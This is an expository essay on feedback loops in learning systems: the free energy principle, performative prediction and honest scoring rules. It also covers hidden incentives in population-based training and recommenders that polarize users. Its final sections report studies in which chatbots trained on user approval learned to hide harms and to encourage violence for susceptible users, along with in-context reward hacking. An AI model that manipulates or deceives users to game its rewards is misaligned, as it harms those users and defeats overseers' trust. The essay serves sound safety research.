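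G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − expected information gain.

Here p̃ is the distribution of preferred observations, so the first term is the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences. Information gain is the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it.

Suppose an agent expects 1 bit of surprise if it stays put and 1.5 bits if it looks around a corner. Looking will tell it which of two equally likely rooms contains food, which is 1 bit of information. The agent subtracts this information from the expected surprise and chooses the action with the lower score. Staying scores 1 and looking scores 0.5, so it looks. An agent that only added up its surprise would also look if finding the food reduced its later surprise by more than half a bit. The information term changes the choice when the reduction is smaller than that.

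The term shrinks as the agent learns. An agent with nothing left to discover returns to whatever its preferences favour, which could be a dark room. Sun and Firestone also object that Seth and colleagues do not say how long the long run is, and that people replay favourite songs from which they have little left to learn. Seth and colleagues concede that the approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

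The derivation of expected free energy is disputed too. Its supporters often present it as what we get by extending variational free energy into the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out that extension by keeping the same terms and averaging over observations that have not happened yet. They call the result the free energy of the future:

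FEF(π) = −E[log p̃(o | x)] + expected information gain.

The information gain now has a plus sign, so minimizing this quantity discourages information gain. Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy. They conclude that the value placed on information is built into expected free energy and does not follow from minimizing free energy.

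They also say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, which may be too strong. If the agent's inference is exact, the first term contains the same information gain with a minus sign, so the two cancel and leave −E[log p̃(o)], the expected surprise. This objective neither penalizes learning nor rewards it for its own sake.

The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, so reducing it limits surprise. Expected free energy is usually a lower bound, and it can fall because information gain has risen, even if surprise has not fallen. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) defines expected free energy in terms of a system settling towards a steady state, and under that definition it is an upper bound on surprisal.

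With a fourth author, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also wrote *Curious Inferences*, which describes the information terms as arising "naturally" from the mathematics. The two papers are easier to reconcile if we start from an objective other than minimizing surprise. Millidge and colleagues propose minimizing the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers, which does give information a value.

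### What each version predicts

Whether an agent of this kind makes its world more orderly depends on its prior and on what it minimizes. For example, an agent might be free to choose among four dinners, to which its prior assigns probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

| What the agent eats | Entropy of its dinners | Average surprisal | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable dinner | 0 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
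| Each dinner as often as the prior says | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits | 0 bits |
| All four equally often | 2 bits | 2.18 bits | 0.18 bits |

Average surprisal is the sum of the entropy of the agent's dinners and their divergence from its prior. An agent that minimizes average surprisal eats the same dinner every night, even though its prior includes variety. An agent that minimizes only the divergence, as Millidge and colleagues propose, eats each dinner as often as its prior predicts. If the prior is even across all four dinners, each has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the first agent has no reason to prefer any pattern, while the second eats all four equally often.

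A prior can also cover sequences of events. If it gives high probability to having a different dinner each night, repetition is surprising. Friston makes a similar point when he says that animals in a changing world must have models that include wandering from state to state. Minimizing surprise under a fixed prior therefore pushes observations towards what the prior makes probable, which may be more or less varied than the world was before.

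A prior that the agent learns from its own history behaves differently. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent in an Italian village that picks dishes at random and comes to prefer whatever it has eaten most. If it has eaten spaghetti six times and three other dishes five times each, and its probabilities equal these frequencies, another plate of spaghetti has a surprisal of 1.81 bits, compared with 2.07 for each of the others. After 20 more dinners of spaghetti, the figures are 0.66 and 3.04 bits. A small chance difference has grown into a strong preference, which makes the agent's behaviour much easier to predict.

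The 2019 paper *Active inference: demystified and compared* tested simulated agents in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into holes. Among agents that started with no preferences, some learned to prefer holes because they came across holes first, while others learned to prefer the frisbee.

SMiRL's density is a prior of this kind, learned within one episode. A click predictor also learns its probabilities from past behaviour. If training rewarded it for acting to reduce its own surprise, it would tend to favour actions that led users to repeat what they had already done, whether or not they had liked it.

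### A description and a training objective

Friston presents the principle as a description of things that already exist. In the 2012 conversation he says that it is "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life" and compares it to natural selection, accepting that both contain a tautology. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* similarly states that an agent does not have to learn what is surprising, because what is surprising "defines the agent". Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework that generates testable hypotheses but is not one itself.

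On this reading, we cannot use the principle to predict whether a particular learning system will make its surroundings more predictable, because the principle is consistent with both a cave animal and an explorer. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing: Avoiding the elephant in the room*, adds that describing behaviour with mathematical precision does not show what mechanism produces it.

The principle does make predictions when it is used as a training objective, because a programmer has to write down the prior. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) used it without a reward signal to solve the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up first to gain speed. According to Junker and colleagues, however, the agent was shown the correct sequence in training before it was allowed to act, so its expectations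 already contained the solution.

More recent work confirms that an agent's behavior depends heavily on its prior. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four agents that had to find their way through a grid and differed only in the preferences they were given. Those with goal shaping, which adds preferences for intermediate steps, performed best but learned less about how the grid worked. Their detailed preferences kept them to the route and gave them less reason to explore.

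Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent, which was rewarded for information, tended towards novelty instead. Neither result resembles the dark room, but none of these agents had learned its preferences from its own past. Some of the FrozenLake agents settled for holes when they learned their preferences that way.

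## Predictions that change what they predict

A system can change its surroundings just by publishing a prediction, as long as people respond to it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field of the same name, uses this example.

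### Stable points and optima

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people are using the model. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

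The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the data that test them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that this model produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. A stable model can be poor because a different model might have led to data that were easier to predict.

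Retraining means deploying a model, collecting the data that follow, fitting the best model to them and deploying that one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least γ, so that any set of data has one clear best model.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
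- The data respond weakly to the model. If two models differ by some amount, their distributions differ by at most ε times that amount, and ε is less than γ/β.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

### A forecast that helps to fulfil itself

Suppose a website publishes a forecast θ of the probability that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, so the true probability is q = 0.1 + 0.8θ. The loss is squared error, which is (1 − θ)² if the concert sells out and θ² if it does not. The performative risk is

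PR(θ) = q(1 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ² = 0.1 + 0.6θ − 0.6θ².

To retrain, the website measures the share of similar concerts that sold out under its last forecast and publishes that share as its next forecast. If it starts at 90 percent, 82 percent of concerts sell out, so the next forecast is 82 percent, followed by 75.6 and 70.5 percent. The forecasts converge because ε is 0.8, which is below γ/β, and γ/β is 1 for squared error. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50 percent, where the share of concerts that sell out equals the forecast. The loss rises from 0.154 to 0.25, the highest value the performative risk can take.

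A system that minimized performative risk would instead move its forecast away from 50 percent, because the risk, 0.25 − 0.6(θ − 0.5)², falls as the forecast gets farther from that point. The risk is lowest at forecasts of 0 and 1, where it is 0.10.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a formula that explains the difference:

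expected squared error = (q − θ)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second is the variance of the outcome, the loss that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. Retraining treats q as given and reduces only the first term. The optimizing system also accounts for its effect on q. By forecasting 0 when the true probability is 10 percent, it adds 0.01 to its loss through inaccuracy but reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.09.

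In this example, therefore, optimizing over consequences favours predictability, but retraining doesn't. If the website deployed a forecast of 0 and then went back to retraining, its next forecasts would be 10, 18 and 24.4 percent, gradually undoing the steering. A company that chooses between models by A/B testing is closer to the optimizing system, because it compares them on the behaviour each one produces.

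Steering must also make the outcome predictable enough to outweigh the forecast's inaccuracy. If we replace 0.8 with a feedback strength b and keep the stable point at 50 percent, the risk becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2b)(θ − 0.5)². Moving the forecast away from 50 percent then lowers the risk only if b is above 0.5. With a stable point elsewhere, a small distortion can lower the risk even when feedback is weaker. If the stable point is 70 percent and b is 0.25, the best forecast is 80 percent, which raises the true probability to 72.5 percent and lowers the risk from 0.210 to 0.205.

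Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart stable points and optima can be. The limit shrinks as the data become less responsive to predictions. For the concert forecast the limit is 1.6, but forecasts only range from 0 to 1, so it rules nothing out. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which performative risk is convex, which makes the optimum much easier to find. In the concert example, the risk is convex only if b is below 0.5.

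### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Now suppose that a forecast of a sell-out puts people off, so that q = 0.9 − 0.8θ. After a forecast of 90 percent, 18 percent of concerts sell out, so the next forecast is 18 percent, followed by 75.6 and 29.5 percent. The forecasts overshoot 50 percent each time but still converge to it. The performative risk is 0.25 + 2.6(θ − 0.5)², which is lowest at this stable point. A system that accounts for its own effects could still make the outcome more certain, since a forecast of 0 makes a sell-out 90 percent likely. But that forecast would be wrong nine times out of ten, and the performative risk would rise from 0.25 to 0.90.

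A forecaster can still have an incentive to steer the outcome when forecasts are self-defeating. If the stable point is 70 percent and b is −0.5, forecasting 65 percent raises the true probability to 72.5 percent and again lowers the loss from 0.210 to 0.205.

When people respond abruptly, there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 100 and 0 percent, and it is completely wrong each time. Abrupt responses are common where an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps for students whose predicted chance falls just below the cutoff.

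Farina and Perdomo show that learners can reach a kind of stability however people respond. Their result covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If we pick at random among the models that such an algorithm has deployed, no fixed model would have done appreciably better on the same data. In the abrupt example, a forecaster could train on all past outcomes instead of just the latest. If its first forecast were 1, the next ones would be 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and they would settle around 0.5 while the event kept alternating between happening and not happening. The learner would then be stable, but its loss would still be about 0.25.

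Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on what people do with it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital forecast. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts death, they help make the prediction come true. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, extra care after discharge may prevent the readmission.

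In financial markets, competition tends to make forecasts self-defeating. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that when traders find a pattern they can exploit, their trades remove it. In elections, published odds could make the predicted result more or less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) suggests that prediction markets are most likely to defeat their own forecasts when a favourite's supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or when the odds mobilize the other side. It leaves open how large any such effect is.

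### When retraining makes the world more predictable

Retraining doesn't systematically make outcomes more predictable, but it can. For a yes/no event, this happens when the event's probability at the stable point is further from 50 percent than it was under the first forecast. The variance q(1 − q), where q is the event's probability, is a convenient measure of unpredictability because it doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy.

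| How people respond | First forecast | Probability of the event under it | Probability at the stable point | Variance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, q = 0.1 + 0.8θ | 90% | 82% | 50% | 0.148 → 0.250 |
| Less popular concert, q = 0.02 + 0.8θ | 50% | 42% | 10% | 0.244 → 0.090 |
| Self-defeating forecast, q = 0.9 − 0.8θ | 90% | 18% | 50% | 0.148 → 0.250 |
| Bank run | 50% | 47.6% | 10% | 0.249 → 0.090 |
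| Bank run | 70% | 71.8% | 90% | 0.202 → 0.090 |

The bank run comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

q = θ − 1.5(θ − 0.1)(θ − 0.6)(θ − 0.9).

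Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The response is steep around 60 percent, so retraining moves the forecast away from that point. A small difference between first forecasts near 60 percent therefore determines whether the bank ends up probably safe or probably ruined. Both outcomes are much more predictable than the starting point, even though the newspaper never tried to influence its readers.

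Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the general linear case, where the average outcome is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, plus b times the prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video might depend partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch. If b is between −1 and 1, retraining makes the prediction converge to the signal divided by 1 − b.

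If b is 0.8, a video that would earn one minute of viewing on quality alone ends up with five. A video of the same quality with a b of 0.9 ends up with ten. Feedback can therefore concentrate viewing on the videos that gain most from promotion, even if they are no better than the others.

Hardt also shows that regularization, a penalty on large predictions, can make retraining converge when feedback would otherwise be too strong. The penalty can also change the outcome. If the concert website adds 0.2θ² to its squared error, its forecasts settle at 25 percent instead of 50, and 30 percent of concerts sell out. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.21 because the penalty keeps the forecasts low, which discourages buyers.

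In Hardt's model, three consecutive forecasts are enough to calculate b, the strength of the feedback. The concert forecasts of 90, 82 and 75.6 percent fall by 8 points and then by 6.4, so b is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The website could then calculate the stable point without further retraining. This doesn't work if ticket demand is also changing for other reasons.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment or a training signal. It is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Squared error and surprisal are both proper when lower values count as better scores, but this guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when they do, proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating a yes/no event, and proposed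 adding audits with a penalty for failing them.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is typical. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. For smooth, randomly chosen responses to the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random responses with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 on average.

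The bank run shows how much harm this could do. Under squared error, the best forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing it makes a run 94.6 percent likely and gives an expected loss of 0.054. The best forecast at the safe end puts the chance of a run at about 3 percent, with an expected loss of 0.078. A newspaper that optimized its score would therefore ruin the bank, because depositors' response to the forecast happens to make ruin slightly more certain than safety.

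For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as we like, if we know a limit on how strongly people respond to forecasts. The penalty for the same error must then vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents near one probability to millions of dollars near another. They prove that no proper scoring rule can get as close when there are three or more outcomes.

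Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each action someone might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of many cases may lead to social distancing that prevents them. A forecaster can instead correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

However, conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to manipulate decisions. Suppose a manager wants to choose the more promising of two projects, which have a 50 percent and a 25 percent chance of success. If the forecasts are honest, the manager picks the first project, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first project only a 20 percent chance, the manager picks the second, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the first project never goes ahead.

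Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general. They propose estimating the variance of the outcomes and subtracting it from the loss, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more certain. For the concert forecast this leaves (q − θ)², which is zero only at 50 percent. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action people take, so it doesn't suit one-off events. It also doesn't favor one honest forecast over another, so an honest forecast of a probable bank run would score the same as an honest forecast that the bank is probably safe.

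*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes giving each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average score of its rivals. If one forecaster tricks the manager into choosing the more predictable project, its rivals' scores rise just as much, so the forecaster gains nothing. A rival can also gain by giving the honest forecast for the better project. Hudson proves that no other kind of rule can do this if it treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike.

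He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training accounted for how forecasts affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters would not.

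### Changing people and learning about them

Even a system whose only goal is to learn has a problem if its predictions change the people it is learning from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on some people works for everyone else. They prove upper limits on its extra error, and these limits grow with the share of the training group whose data change in response to predictions. A job centre that uses predictions to assign more people to training courses may help more of them, but it then has weaker grounds for expecting its model to work elsewhere.

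In the worst case, the training group fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A navigation app might test a new model on San Francisco drivers who follow its predictions, then release it to drivers across the Bay Area who do the reverse. The model's low test error would partly reflect its influence on the San Francisco drivers, and would be a misleading guide to how well it predicts the wider group.

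Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their upper limits on error with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them (3 percent). If predictions had caused those changes, the model's error in the population could exceed its training error by up to 0.30 nats (0.43 bits) of average surprisal, at 95 percent confidence. Almost all of that, 0.29 nats, comes from the people whose characteristics changed. This upper limit is cautious, and it is large compared with the average surprisal of 0.69 nats from always forecasting 50 percent.

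Missing data cause another problem, because a lender sees whether people repay only for those it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on data from these borrowers can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable point. The paper proposes a modified objective that keeps the model within a limited distance of the true model.

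These results don't show how strongly real people respond to predictions. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no dataset that records how a real population's behaviour changed as an institution deployed one model after another, according to their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Collecting one would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and people may take years to adjust to a new model. Researchers instead invent the response, sometimes adding it to real data, so a feedback strength such as 0.8 is an assumption.

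## When training finds the incentive to make the task easier

In the concert example, retraining moved the forecast towards 50 percent. Only a system that optimized over the effects of its own forecasts had a reason to push demand to an extreme. Krueger and colleagues asked whether designers who want the first kind of system can accidentally get the second by changing how a learner trains but not how it is scored. They built a simulated news service and two tests small enough to work through by hand.

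### Present, revealed and pursued

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A news recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers. This incentive stays hidden if the recommender is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the accuracy of its current predictions. But if a second program compares several recommenders every few weeks and keeps the most accurate, the incentive is revealed, because the program's choices depend on which readers have left.

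Engineers routinely hide incentives from learning systems. For example, they keep the test set out of training because a classifier could score better by memorizing the answers. Training a recommender on a fixed log of old clicks similarly hides the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues consider this protection fragile, because an engineer who doesn't know about the incentive may reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

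If a learner doesn't change its users' behaviour, the incentive to do so may be hidden, or the learner may be too weak to act on it. The tests therefore make the undesirable behaviour very easy to learn, so a learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed at all.

### A prediction test

At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any information to go on. Both have an average of zero:

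y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1).

The state s is 0 if the learner's last prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared error summed over the two numbers.

| What the learner always predicts | Loss on y₁ | Loss on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
| 0 for y₁, just above 0.5 for y₂ | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A bad prediction for y₂ adds 0.25 to the loss and removes all the variation in y₁ at the next step, so it lowers the long-run loss if σ² is above 0.25. With a σ² of 1, for example, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25. The learner has no more information about y₁ or y₂ than before, so the reduction comes entirely from steering.

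Ordinary training should not find this solution. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, and in every state the current loss on y₂ is lowest when the prediction is zero. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂.

### A game against one's own past

The test for reinforcement learning adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, an agent plays against its own previous move.

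| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. If the agent valued the next reward at γ times the current one, cooperating would be the better choice whenever γ was above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes the agent myopic, so it should always defect.

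Confusingly, cooperation is the failure here. It stands for accepting a worse score now to create a situation in which later scores will be better. For example, a recommender might show someone a less appealing article today to make them easier to predict tomorrow.

### Which learners fail

Plain myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learners while they train. It runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copying is the outer loop, and each learner's own training is the inner loop.

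The inner loop remained myopic, and the outer loop evaluated each learner only by its score at the last step of the interval. Even so, large populations with short intervals often failed. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that sacrifices its current score, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

The outer loop's longer horizon is part of the explanation. The inner loop gives an action no credit for what happens afterwards, but the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when earlier actions have had time to raise later rewards. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the whole interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

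Population-based training, however, failed even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was picking up a correlation between an agent's present policy and its past moves. If an agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1)/2,

which increases with p. The inner loop compares actions with the previous move held fixed, and in that comparison cooperating always costs 0.5. The outer loop compares whole agents, and an agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so.

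They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The agents themselves do not learn, but at each step a copy of the best agent replaces the worst. The table follows the example until cooperation returns, with ties broken in whichever way keeps the example simplest.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
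| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
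| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | None needed |

Defection spreads to one more agent because it benefits the defector once. After that, the defectors suffer the consequences of their own last move, and copies of the cooperators replace them.

### A failure without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested a myopic form of Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Their agent chose at random 10 percent of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

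The averages don't take the previous move into account. During a long spell of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly and earns −0.5 each time, until the average for cooperating is higher again. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed around −0.07. The agent's behavior came from these misleading averages, not from a plan to improve its future.

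This failure occurred in three of five runs, but in only 10 of a larger set of 30 that included those five. To produce it, the researchers had to set the previous move to cooperation and give the agent an artificial memory of earning −0.5 by defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Once established, though, the failure could last through runs of 50,000 steps.

Together the tests show that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. They do not show how often this matters, since Krueger and colleagues designed both to make changing the environment cheap and profitable. (Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner inherits the benefit, removed most of the failures.)

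### A simulated news service

The news service has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network that sees the reader's type, chooses an article for the top position. The reader then clicks on an article. Two things change as a result:

- Readers of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.
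- Their interest in that type of article grows, at the expense of their other interests.

The programmers built the environment so that the audience and its interests shift no matter which recommender is running. The experiment tests whether an outer loop makes the shift faster or larger.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, and gave every recommender its own copy of the readers. They compared ordinary training with a version that replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. This outer loop changed only which networks survived.

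With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might cause more shift because they show people what already interests them, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with and without the outer loop at equal levels of accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more shift in both the audience and its interests above 60 percent accuracy, and with less below it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The smaller shift at low accuracy may have a simpler cause. Recommenders with an outer loop reached a given accuracy sooner, when readers had had less time to change.

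The results held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than its interests. The published equations also seem incomplete. They limit how strongly a reader can prefer one type of article, and with ten types no article could attract more than about 24 percent of a reader's clicks. No recommender could then be right 60 percent of the time, so the simulation presumably used a click rule that favored readers' preferred articles more strongly.

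A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender has scored best lately is running an outer loop by hand. But in the simulations, each recommender had its own readers, so it benefited from the changes it caused. When several versions serve the same people on a platform, a version that makes those people easier to predict also helps the other versions. How strongly selection favors versions that steer their users therefore depends on how long each version keeps the same users.

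### Recommenders that plan ahead

An engineer can also reveal the incentive deliberately by training a recommender on long-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied such recommenders in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The recommender has a record of a user's clicks but not of the opinions behind them. Two students might click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Recommendations can change users' opinions, which affect their later clicks.

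They call the result user tampering and define when it is learnable and when a recommender exploits it. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can change the user's opinions and doing so would raise its expected reward. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not affect opinions. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off, but they can't do that on a real platform, so the second definition is hard to apply there.

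In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. Each user has a fixed starting probability of clicking on each source. Showing left-wing users a right-wing article makes them more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75 percent. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media users who became more polarized after seeing opposing views, but they simplified it heavily.

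One of the users starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other sources. If those chances stayed the same, always showing left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, showing those first would get 0.8 clicks, and 22 left-wing articles would then get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. This order would still get more clicks if it took 16 right-wing articles. A myopic learner would never try it, because the first right-wing article has only a 10 percent chance of a click, compared with 40 percent for a left-wing one.

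The recommender used ordinary Q-learning, this time with credit for later clicks. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles while it inferred their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it went back to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the pattern was the same for users who were not in its training. It had no way of polarizing the centrist user, so it just recommended what that user already liked.

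A crude policy that only occasionally polarized anyone did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy when a much less manipulative one offered similar rewards. The similar rewards also mean that the recommender gained little from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also found in simulations that recommenders can learn to influence people, and they tested penalties for changing users.

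The simulation supports the part of Russell's hypothesis that says a recommender with a long horizon can learn to change people if doing so increases its reward. It does not show that such a system favors predictable people. When a user's chance of clicking rises from 30 to 50 percent, the recommender gets more reward, but the user becomes harder to predict, with entropy rising from 0.88 bits to 1. At 75 percent, entropy is down to 0.81 bits. Greater predictability is a by-product here, and it appears only if the user's chance of clicking rises far enough.

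### Language models trained on approval

A language model learning to predict the next word of a fixed text has no such incentive, because its predictions cannot change the text. The incentive can appear when developers then train the model on people's ratings, because its replies can affect how people rate it. The unit tests are not much help here because they evaluate training methods, and a finished model that played the game through a prompt might cooperate only because it was imitating people who plan ahead.

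Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment on larger models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, to produce more of the replies that users liked and fewer of those they disliked, with other language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

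In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This resembles the game against one's past self because an earlier message changes the user, and the user's later rating rewards the chatbot for that change. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic.

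In another setting, users described a problem to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging violence, theft or drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving other users sound advice. After training, it scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The chatbot mostly exploited users as they were, since it could earn the reward with a single reply and didn't have to change them first.

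Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps. Harm was not significantly higher than with one or two steps, but they attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better long-horizon method would learn. The study involved no real users, and its results are about ratings and harmful behaviour, not how predictable people became.

A model may not need further training to find such an incentive. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues describe systems that pursue an objective during use and cause harmful side effects. In their example, an agent deployed to increase engagement on Twitter can look up its earlier tweets for information about what works before writing new ones.

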